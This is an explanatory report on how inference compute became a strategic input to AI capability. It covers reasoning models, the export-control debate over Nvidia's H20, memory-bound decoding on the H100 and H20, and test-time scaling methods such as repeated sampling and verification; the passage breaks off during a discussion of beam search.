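# Why Inference Compute Became a Strategic Input to AI Capability

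## Background: training, inference and the change after 2024

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, and inference compute is the computation this takes. Until 2024, AI companies and governments treated it mainly as the running cost of answering users after the expensive work of training was over. Since then, companies have also used inference to make their models more capable. This has reopened the questions of which chips matter most for advanced AI and which ones the United States should keep from China.

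### Training a model and running it

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. In pre-training, the first stage and traditionally by far the largest, developers pass trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code through the model. At each position, the training software compares the prediction with the token that followed and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Post-training covers all later training, such as adjusting the model to give answers that human raters prefer.

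During inference the parameters stay fixed. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, the software picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs.

Two rules of thumb give the cost of each activity in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a single pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Inference needs nothing more. Training adds a backward pass, the calculation of how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. With N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens at inference:

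$$C_{\text{training}} \approx 6ND \qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2NT$$

Researchers still count this way; *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, uses the same factors. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses round numbers for a GPT-4-class model: a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. Pre-training then takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one answer about 2 × 10¹⁵, so inference matches pre-training compute after 30 billion answers, a number that popular services do reach. Ord adds that deployment apparently uses more compute than training for most commercial frontier systems. Inference therefore already used a lot of compute before 2024, and the later change was in its purpose.

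Both rules need adjusting for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few, so N must be the number of active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, generating a token takes about 80 billion FLOP, rather than the 1.2 trillion calculated from the full parameter count.

For very long outputs, however, 2 FLOP per parameter is an underestimate, because it leaves out the computation that relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues omitted this because they worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, where it hardly matters. By their formula, the extra computation as a share of 2N is the length of the text divided by twelve times the width of the model (the number of values that represent each token inside it). For a model 10,000 values wide, the extra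 is under 1% at 1,024 tokens and about 55% at 65,536, a length that reasoning models can reach. Newer designs reduce it but do not eliminate it. The rules also count only arithmetic, but text generation is often limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

### Why policy followed pre-training

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and training compute grow. The curve is shallow, with an exponent of 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute lowers the error measure by about 11%. But the trend held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could spend more on a training run with some confidence of getting a better model. Companies did so, and the compute used in language-model pre-training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Ord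 cites. That multiplies to more than 600-fold over four years.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), Heim, Anderljung and colleagues attributed recent progress largely to increases in training compute and proposed governing AI through it. Training runs are also well suited to regulation because each happens once, benefits from having its chips in one place, and has a size the developer can calculate in advance from the 6ND rule. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, and California later adopted the same figure. Ord's round-number model would fall between the two. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) described compute governance as still, in practice, the governance of training.

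The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, recorded around the end of 2024, Lennart Heim, a compute-policy researcher then at RAND, recalled that the 2022 discussions hardly mentioned frontier AI and that the subject came in with the 2023 revision. So although critics often describe the rules as designed to stop China from training frontier models, the focus on training was partly a rationale that officials and analysts attached to rules already in force.

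### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model. A reasoning model is trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed o1's reasoning ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

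That jump reflects both o1's additional training and its much longer answers. OpenAI's other figures separate the two better. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The model's parameters didn't change, so this part of the gain came from inference and selection alone. OpenAI also published two charts, one showing accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and the other showing it rising with more time to think. Both have logarithmic compute axes, so each further gain required multiplying the compute. Within a week, the Georgetown research centre CSET (2024) predicted an industry that combined huge up-front spending on training with heavy continuous spending on inference.

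OpenAI kept o1's reasoning traces hidden. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and an account of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by rewarding an ordinary pre-trained model for correct final answers in the required format, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens during training, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model generated 16 complete attempts at each training question, so a good deal of the training consisted of inference. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, compared with the tens of millions that leading companies often spent on pre-training one model.

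By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), and R1 had become part of the debate over chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) described how DeepSeek's low costs encouraged people who thought frontier AI no longer required masses of cutting-edge hardware. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) countered that a company with more chips can still run more experiments and serve users faster, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip embargo as the firm's main constraint. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* (2025), Heim and Huang argued that it was too early to judge the controls, because effective restrictions had begun only in October 2023.

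### The claim about inference chips

The following sections examine the claim that arose from this dispute. Inference now contributes to capability in three ways: longer reasoning when a model answers, reinforcement learning on text the model generates, and synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written, rewritten or filtered. Chips that are good at inference therefore matter for building frontier models as well as for serving them. Here, an AI chip means a processor built to do a very large number of a model's calculations in parallel, usually in a data centre. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly.

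The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made nearly the same claim in the spring of 2025. Its analysts wrote that the export rules dated from a time when inference was a small part of frontier development, and they wanted the rules extended to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China legally. Venkat Somala made the same recommendation that March in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, but gave more reasons. Besides reasoning models and the synthetic data they produce, Somala cited AI agents, which call on a model continuously as they work through a task, and automated AI research. Somala argued that more inference capacity lets a company run more automated researchers in parallel, so a small early lead could compound. The essay called inference capacity "a primary determinant of the speed and trajectory of AI innovation".

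Heim's version was more cautious. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim described reasoning as a new paradigm alongside pre-training and expected larger pre-trained models to reason better. He also thought that HBM mattered more for deployment than for training. His account does not by itself establish the stronger conclusion about chips, which requires that inference contribute a substantial share of new capability and depend on different chip properties than pre-training does. If the same chips were best for both, the shift would increase demand for chips in general without giving special importance to chips like the H20. In early 2025, the evidence that inference contributed a substantial share of new capability consisted largely of o1, which was a few months old, and R1, which was a few weeks old.

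### Inference at deployment and inference inside training

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of an essay first published in February 2025, distinguishes two uses of inference. Inference-at-deployment is additional compute used to serve a request. In inference-during-training, a developer uses the additional compute to get better work out of a model and then trains on the results. The chips may perform identical operations in both cases, but the two uses differ in who has to own or rent the chips, for how long, and where the improvement ends up.

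If a company deploying a model gets better answers by spending a hundred times as much compute on each, its chips can serve only 1% as many requests at once. Whoever runs the model, whether the developer, a cloud provider or a firm that has downloaded the weights, pays for the extra compute on every question, and the total cost grows with the number of users. Because the improvement is not in the weights, a thief who copied them would still have to pay for that compute. Ord therefore expects this kind of scaling to make weights somewhat less valuable to steal and open models somewhat less important. The exception is anyone who wants only a few answers to very hard or dangerous questions, who may be able to afford even a hundredfold or thousandfold cost a handful of times.

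Deployment can also be spread over many data centres, because separate questions can be answered independently. This makes it harder for governments to monitor. Greater use of inference also weakens thresholds based on training compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold, which might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. He concedes that many techniques stop improving long before inference is scaled up that far.

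Ord's example of inference inside training is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. It began with a random network that estimated the best moves and the likely winner from a board position. During self-play, the program ran this network thousands of times per move to search possible continuations, and so played better than the network could unaided. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves selected by the search, ran the search again with the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185 on Elo, the scale used for chess and Go players, against 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, the network rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The compute used for search during training had therefore put professional-level play into the network's weights, but the other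 2,130 points still required search at every move.

When the gain is built into the weights, the developer needs the chips before release, however many people later use the model. After that, every user gets the benefit at the ordinary price of an answer, as does anyone who copies the weights. If the gains instead come at deployment, companies in a country cut off from good inference chips could have a first-rate model but be able to offer its best performance to only a few customers, whereas gains made during training would leave them struggling to produce such a model at all. They could, however, recover much of that loss whenever a foreign developer published one.

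It is uncertain how far language models can repeat AlphaGo Zero's improvement. Every game of Go ends with a clear winner, but most uses of language have no such clear measure of success. In October 2025, Ord noted that no company had yet been seen to make the full cycle work for language models, and he counted this as evidence against it. Reasoning models already combine training and inference in a simpler way. Reinforcement learning builds the ability to reason at length into R1's weights, but that ability is useful only if someone pays for thousands of extra tokens at inference. Heim expected the line between training and deployment to blur further because existing models already generate data and feedback for their successors. In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI doubted that either training or inference would crowd out the other. Developers can usually trade some training compute for inference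 compute at similar performance, and earlier techniques that allowed such trades had left the two budgets roughly equal. Epoch AI called its extension of this pattern to reasoning models a speculative guess.

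## How a chip generates text, and why memory often sets the limit

Pre-training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but text generation often leaves most of them idle because memory can't supply numbers as fast as the chip can process them. When that happens, weak arithmetic does little to slow a chip with fast memory, such as the H20. The size of the slowdown depends on how many users share the chip, how long their texts are, and how the model is designed.

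### Prefill and decode

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. The model is a stack of layers, often 60 or 80, and each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and mixes those tokens' values in proportion to how well their keys match. The feed-forward part then transforms each token separately. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. The output at the end of the prompt gives the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

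During prefill the chip also saves every layer's keys and values in memory, in a store called the KV cache. The chip uses them to generate later tokens, and without the cache it would have to recompute them for the entire text at every step.

During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time. The software feeds the latest token into the first layer. The chip fetches that layer's weights from memory, uses them to compute the token's query, key and value, and appends the key and value to the cache. It then reads the cached keys and values of all the earlier tokens to calculate attention, and passes the result through the feed-forward weights. The chip repeats this for each remaining layer, using that layer's own weights and cache. The software then picks the next token and the pass starts again. Each pass needs the token produced by the previous one, so it can't begin until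 that pass has finished.

The processor has to read the weights from memory again at every step because it has no room to keep them. The H100's shared on-chip cache holds 60 MB, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026), whereas the weights of a large model take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The processor applies each weight it reads to every token of the prompt during prefill, but to only one token during decode.

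Serving software makes better use of each trip by batching, which means running a decode step for many users' texts together. Each weight then works on one token from every text in the batch. Batching doesn't reduce the cost of reading KV caches, because each text has its own. If the weights take up W bytes, each of b sequences is S tokens long, and the cache takes k bytes per token, one step moves about

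$$W + b \cdot S \cdot k \ \text{ bytes}$$

As the batch grows, each user's share of W shrinks, but each still adds S × k.

### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves from memory. The roofline rule uses it to put a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{speed} \le \min(C,\ B \times I)$$

Here C is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, B its memory bandwidth and I the intensity of the job. The two ceilings meet at an intensity of C/B, the ridge point. Below the ridge, extra arithmetic capacity brings no gain; above it, extra bandwidth brings none. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, gives these specifications for the standard H100 and the H20:

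| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.00 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s | 296 trillion FLOP/s |
| Ridge point | about 590 FLOP per byte | about 74 FLOP per byte |

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic to 15% of the H100's to meet the export rules, but gave it more memory and more bandwidth.

With 8-bit weights, each weight occupies one byte and is used in two operations per sequence. Ignoring caches, decode therefore has an intensity of 2 FLOP per byte at batch size 1 and 2b at batch size b. With 16-bit weights these figures halve, which is why *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts single-sequence decode at one to two FLOP per byte. At an intensity of 2, the H100 can use at most 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity and the H20 2.7%. Prefill's intensity is far above both chips' ridge points. For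 a DeepSeek-style model and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, Liu calculated that prefill would take at least 256 milliseconds on sixteen H20s and 38 on sixteen H100s, assuming both chips reach half their peak rate.

Measurements show the same gap between the phases. Siavashi and colleagues profiled four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with more memory and bandwidth. In prefill, the main matrix multiplications ran the arithmetic units at 92% of peak. In decode with one to eight sequences, these multiplications averaged 7.9%, while memory ran at about 64%. Even 7.9% overstates the useful work, because the H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of at least 64 rows and the hardware counter includes empty rows. For one multiplication in Llama 3 8B at batch size 1, the counter showed 6.9% of peak, but the useful arithmetic was 0.11%.

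Better software can't recover most of this idle capacity. By the roofline rule, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that a job uses equals the share of bandwidth it uses, multiplied by the ratio of the job's intensity to the ridge point. In Liu's example, a decode job with an intensity of 11 on an H20 can use only 12% of the arithmetic capacity when it uses 80% of the bandwidth. Somala put typical arithmetic use at about 10% for generation and 30–50% for training. Newer chips tend to widen the gap because, by Somala's figures, arithmetic capacity has grown about threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) found that decoding stays memory-bound on Nvidia chips up to the B200, using a few percent of their nominal arithmetic capacity.

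At batch size 1, a chip may not reach its bandwidth limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) traced part of the delay in short-context decoding on an H100 to the time spent launching the many small programs that make up each step. With a technique that reduces this overhead, the H100 took 11.8 milliseconds per token on a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An L4, a smaller Nvidia chip with an eleventh of the bandwidth, took 17.4 milliseconds with compressed weights. When launch time dominates, the H20's extra bandwidth speeds up decoding less than the roofline predicts.

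### The H100 and the H20 on a 70-billion-parameter model

Take a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time for one decode step on short texts as the longer of two times, one for reading the weights and one for the arithmetic:

$$t = \max\left(\frac{70 \times 10^9}{B},\ \frac{2 \times 70 \times 10^9 \times b}{C}\right)$$

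Reading the weights takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20. The arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds per sequence on the H100 and 0.47 on the H20. At batch size 1, reading takes far longer than arithmetic on both chips, so the H20 is 1.2 times as fast as the H100. Adding sequences to the batch adds no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which happens at 37 sequences on the H20 and 295 on the H100. Beyond that point, a larger batch slows every user down and doesn't increase the total number of tokens per second.

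| Batch size | H100, tokens per second | H20, tokens per second | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 | H20, 1.2 times |
| 32 | 1,530 | 1,830 | H20, 1.2 times |
| 64 | 3,060 | 2,110 | H100, 1.4 times |
| 128 | 6,130 | 2,110 | H100, 2.9 times |
| 295 or more | 14,100 | 2,110 | H100, 6.7 times |

Computation overtakes memory reads as the limit on speed at about 44 sequences. However, this calculation ignores the KV caches, which take time to read and occupy memory. After loading the weights, a single H100 has 10 GB left for them.

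### Long reasoning traces

Suppose the model has the attention layout of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer saves keys and values for eight attention heads (units that calculate attention in parallel), and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At 8 bits per number, the cache takes 164 kilobytes per token. An exchange of 1,000 tokens needs 0.16 GB, and a reasoning trace of 32,768 tokens needs 5.4 GB. The 10 GB left on one H100 would hold 295 sequences only if they averaged about 200 tokens each.

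Operators therefore usually spread a model of this size over several chips. The next table gives upper limits for an eight-chip server. The limits account for cache reads and attention arithmetic, and assume that the chips communicate instantly and that caches fill all the memory the weights leave free.

| Tokens per sequence | Sequences that fit: eight H100s | Sequences that fit: eight H20s | Total tokens per second: eight H100s | Total tokens per second: eight H20s |
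|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 3,397 | 4,160 | 111,000 | 16,600 |
| 8,192 | 424 | 520 | 17,800 | 14,700 |
| 32,768 | 106 | 130 | 4,400 | 5,400 |

With short texts, the H100s have their full 6.7-fold advantage over the H20s. At 8,192 tokens the advantage shrinks to 1.2-fold, and at 32,768 tokens the H20s are 1.2 times as fast as the H100s. This happens because reading the cache in this model has an intensity of 16 FLOP per byte at any batch size, which is below the ridge of both chips. Once cache reads dominate, memory bandwidth therefore determines the speed.

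The 2-FLOP-per-parameter rule also understates how much GPU time long traces need. Between the first and last rows, the arithmetic per token rises by about 60%, but the H100s' output falls 25-fold. The chip rereads the cache for all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one, so the cache traffic for a whole trace grows with the square of its length. A model that thinks for twice as long can therefore need well over twice as much GPU time.

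Siavashi and colleagues ran into this limit in their tests. The weights of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, took up 62 of their chip's 94 GB of memory. They could run 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, but only four of 16,384. With the smaller Qwen3-14B, they could run 32 sequences of 16,384 tokens. Going from one sequence to 32 raised attention's share of the step from 10.5% to 49.5%, and the time per token, averaged over the batch, fell only about fourfold. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SortedRL* that reinforcement learning faces the same limit when generating rollouts.

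### The claim that the H20 is 20% faster

The claim goes back to November 2023, before the H20 entered mass production. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis, stated that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference". In April 2025, IFP cited the article to state that the H20 was 20% faster at inference, and used the figure to argue for a ban. IFP noted that the H100 was much better for pre-training, but did not qualify the inference figure. Somala made a narrower claim, that the H20 generated 20% more tokens per second at peak and had a 25% shorter wait between tokens at low batch sizes.

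The H20 has 1.19 times the memory bandwidth of the H100, so the claim is about right whenever memory is the limit on both chips. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this is the case for batches of up to about 37 short texts per chip, or for texts of tens of thousands of tokens. The claim is wrong for prefill and for large batches of short texts, where the H100 can be more than six times as fast. The comparison also depends on the version of each chip. The H100 NVL has 3.9 TB/s of bandwidth, which would cut the H20's lead to about 3%. The later H20-3e has 4.8 TB/s, 43% more than the standard H100.

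Sources disagree about how often real services run small batches. Siavashi and colleagues write that production systems rarely reach 25 sequences, because users would have to wait too long. Large operators evidently exceed that. In *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, the Chinese AI company StepFun (2025) cites a rate of 2,324 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3, with no user waiting more than 50 milliseconds per token. At that rate, each chip has up to about 116 sequences in progress. By StepFun's count of the operations per token, this uses roughly 17% of an H100-class chip's peak arithmetic, well above the small-batch measurements. IFP's unqualified statement therefore fits a small service, or one that handles long reasoning traces, better than a popular chatbot with short conversations. But the model's design can reverse the result even for long traces.

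### How DeepSeek's designs move the limit

Llama 3 and Qwen3 use grouped attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the cache further. Each layer saves one list of 576 numbers per token, and all 128 heads use it. During decode, each head works directly on the compressed numbers, without first expanding them back into separate keys and values. The software folds that expansion into the calculations before and after attention, so the chip reads fewer bytes but does more arithmetic on each one.

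StepFun compared the two designs for texts of 8,192 tokens with 8-bit caches. For each token it generates, DeepSeek-V3 reads 288 MB of cache, compared with 789 MB for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, but does almost six times as much attention arithmetic. The intensity of DeepSeek-V3's MLA is 512 FLOP per byte, compared with 32 for Qwen3's attention. An intensity of 512 is close to the H100's ridge and about seven times the H20's, so MLA can run efficiently on an H100 but is limited by arithmetic speed on an H20.

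Meng and Pan (2026), engineers at the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, tested this directly in *GQLA*. They built a form of attention that can use the same weights to run either in MLA's compressed form or as grouped attention. They timed both on an H20-3e and on an H800, an earlier export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth but slower links to other chips. The test covered only attention, on 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The H800 was 5.5 times as fast as the H20-3e in the compressed form, but the H20-3e was 35% faster with grouped attention, which is most of its 43% advantage in memory bandwidth.

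Somala also argues that MLA makes short and medium texts more dependent on arithmetic but that long texts remain memory-bound. StepFun's analysis contradicts this for attention on an H20. Cache reads and attention arithmetic both grow in proportion to the length of the text, so their ratio stays the same and arithmetic remains the limit as the text gets longer. Assuming perfect utilisation and rental prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20, StepFun estimated that decoding with DeepSeek-V3 at 32,768 tokens costs about $0.21 per million tokens on H800s and $0.50 on H20s. For Qwen3 235B, the H20 is cheaper, at $0.21 compared with $0.54 on H800s. StepFun made these estimates to promote its own model, Step-3, but Meng and Pan's timings support the same conclusion.

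Users of the H20 can recover some of the loss. If several chips divide the heads among themselves, each does less arithmetic but still reads the whole compressed cache, so the intensity falls. Meng and Pan found that splitting the heads eight ways cut the H800's lead from 5.5-fold to 3.3-fold. They also converted a DeepSeek-V3.1 model to run with grouped attention. On eight H20-3e chips, it produced 22–35% more tokens per second than in compressed form. Its average score on eight tests was close to the original's, but it became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. *FlashMLA-ETAP* (2025) describes a program that reorders MLA's calculations to suit the H20.

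DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design makes memory the limit even at larger batch sizes. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer sends a token to eight of its 256 expert blocks, and different tokens go to different experts. Liu calculates that a batch of 64 sequences uses about 87% of a layer's experts, so the chips have to read nearly the whole model but do only the arithmetic of a much smaller one. On an H20, a dense model's arithmetic takes as long as reading its weights when the batch has 37 sequences. For a DeepSeek-style model, leaving attention aside, the batch has to be 18 times larger, or about 670 sequences. On an H100, the same factor raises the batch size from 295 to more than 5,000.

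Liu analyzes both designs together, using a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on sixteen H20s. The analysis combines the chips' specifications with communication delays measured on a real cluster. For 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens, with the heads split sixteen ways, one step needs 19.7 milliseconds of memory traffic and 3.0 milliseconds of arithmetic. The H20's weak arithmetic therefore hardly affects speed in this setting, even with MLA.

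### Speed per user, total output and the links between chips

An operator can use the same chips to answer a few users quickly or many users slowly. If the chips communicated instantly, the eight H100s running the 70-billion-parameter model on texts of 8,192 tokens would give a single user about 376 tokens per second. With 424 users, the server would produce 17,800 tokens per second in total, but each user would get only 42. A reasoning trace of 32,768 tokens would then take 13 minutes, compared with about a minute and a half for a user with the server to themselves. The H20 has the same tradeoff because it also needs 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory once, though its larger memory lets it hold about a fifth more sequences.

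Adding chips speeds up each user's answer because each chip reads a smaller share of the weights. But the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and this takes longer as the group grows. In Erdil's model, each hop between neighbouring chips takes a millionth of a second. For the 70-billion-parameter example with short texts, answers are fastest in his model with about sixteen H100s, at 3.2 milliseconds per token, or about 310 tokens per second. Each token then costs about two and a half times the minimum. With 64 chips, the time per token would rise to 4.8 milliseconds.

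Real exchanges can be much slower than estimated. On the cluster of sixteen H20s, Liu measured 33 millionths of a second for each exchange, compared with about six in Erdil's model for a group of that size. Most of the measured time was software overhead rather than sending data between chips. A single user of the DeepSeek-style model could get at most 205 tokens per second, and exchanges would take 4.0 of the 4.9 milliseconds per token. For one user on many chips, communication can therefore limit speed more than either memory or arithmetic.

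The largest models need several chips. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 GB in 8-bit form, which is more than the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s, although they would fit on eight H20s. Mixture-of-experts models also send each token across the network to the chips that hold its experts, and then send the results back. StepFun calculated the smallest share of its experts a model could use per token without the network becoming the limit, assuming DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, typical network links and 50 milliseconds per token. The minimum was 5.8% on H800s and 0.7% on H20s. It is lower on the H20 because that chip does less arithmetic per second, so it needs fewer tokens to be fully used. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 3.5%, below the H800's minimum. DeepSeek partly compensates by spreading the model over 320 chips for decoding. StepFun designed Step-3 to use about 8% and runs it on 32 chips. In its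 own comparison, StepFun reported 4,039 tokens per second per chip for Step-3 and 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3.

How an operator divides the model among chips also affects the trade-off between speed and the number of users. When Liu split every layer across all sixteen H20s, each chip had to store the whole compressed cache for every user, and the cluster could hold only about 70 sequences of 8,192 tokens. When each chip instead handled attention for its own users and held a share of the experts, the cluster could hold about 644, but the top speed for a single user fell from 205 tokens per second to 85. Scaling Liu's figures to 644 sequences gives roughly 21 milliseconds of memory traffic per step, 30 of arithmetic and 44 of communication. At that load, faster links between servers would help more than faster memory. Within each server, the H20's links run at up to 900 GB/s, the same speed as the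 H100's, according to IFP.

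## Spending more compute on each answer

An operator can often get a better answer from a trained model by using more inference compute on the question. Researchers call compute used this way test-time compute. The model can write a longer reasoning trace before it answers, or attempt the question many times so that software can pick one of the results. Both methods multiply the number of tokens, but they load the chips differently and fail for different reasons.

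### Longer traces and repeated attempts

Because a model reads back what it has written, its reasoning trace works like scratch paper. The model can split a problem into steps, carry an intermediate result forward, check it, and start again if it is wrong. Models that have only been pre-trained make poor use of a long trace, and reinforcement learning trains them to use it well.

The serving software can run the same prompt several times, picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities so that the attempts differ. It then chooses among them. Majority voting takes the most common final answer. Best-of-n selection scores n finished attempts with a verifier and keeps the highest-scoring one. The verifier can be a program, such as a set of software tests, or another model trained to judge answers. Search compares attempts before they are finished, drops the weak ones and extends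 the rest.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes total tokens, which measure compute, from sequential tokens, which the model must generate one after another and which set the minimum wait. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section could generate 32,768 tokens as a single trace or as 32 attempts of 1,024 tokens in one batch. The single trace requires 32,768 consecutive decode steps and about 88 terabytes of KV cache reads. The batch requires 1,024 steps and about 2.7 terabytes of reads, because no attempt has to reread another's text. For a model with this kind of attention, the H100 is therefore better suited to many short attempts and the H20 to one long trace.

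### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. So

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a p = 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the chance that all k = 50 attempts fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore about 92%.

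If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 90% chance of at least one success takes roughly 2.3/p attempts. That is about 22 attempts when p is 10%, 45 when it is 5%, and 2,300 when it is 0.1%. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and putting a benchmark's average score into it overestimates how many questions repeated attempts will solve. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds its model of repeated sampling around this problem. For example, if a model averages 5% on a benchmark because it has a 5% chance on every question, 50 attempts at each will solve 92% of them. If it instead has a 10% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, the average is the same, but 50 attempts will solve just under 50%, and further attempts will add almost nothing.

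### Picking the right attempt

Generating 50 answers helps only if the operator can identify a correct one. An operator who picks one at random will be right 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt, but will have used 50 times as much compute.

How much of the 92% survives depends on the verifier's errors. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt but also some fraction f of the wrong ones, and the software picks at random from whatever it accepts. Among accepted attempts, the share that is correct is

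$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

This share doesn't depend on k, so it caps the success rate however many attempts the operator buys. For p = 5%:

| Wrong attempts accepted | Success rate with 50 attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |

A verifier that catches 95% of wrong answers still loses almost half the gain. The loss is larger on harder questions, because correct attempts are rarer while the verifier accepts wrong ones at the same rate.

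Majority voting needs no verifier, but it works only when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, 50 attempts will produce two or three correct answers on average. If it makes one particular mistake 20% of the time, that mistake will appear about ten times, and more attempts will only make the wrong result more certain. A 5% success rate can still be enough if the wrong answers are scattered widely. As attempts increase, accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most frequent answer is correct. When OpenAI replaced voting with a learned scoring function and used far more attempts, o1's AIME score rose by another ten points, probably in part because the correct answer had been outvoted on some questions.

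Repeated attempts are best suited to mathematics and programming, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests but has no comparable way to check an essay or a business plan. Pass@k scores can also be misleading on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing among four options gets at least one of ten attempts right 94% of the time.

### When longer traces help

Agarwal and colleagues compared these strategies on eight open models, generating more than thirty billion tokens. The questions came from three AIME exams and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, biology and chemistry. No strategy was best for every model and difficulty, but for a given type of model, the best strategy performed better as the compute budget grew.

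Beam search was the clearest case of extra compute failing to help. It keeps and extends the partial answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, which aren't always the ones with correct reasoning. Widening the beam uses more compute, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. With R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two candidates.

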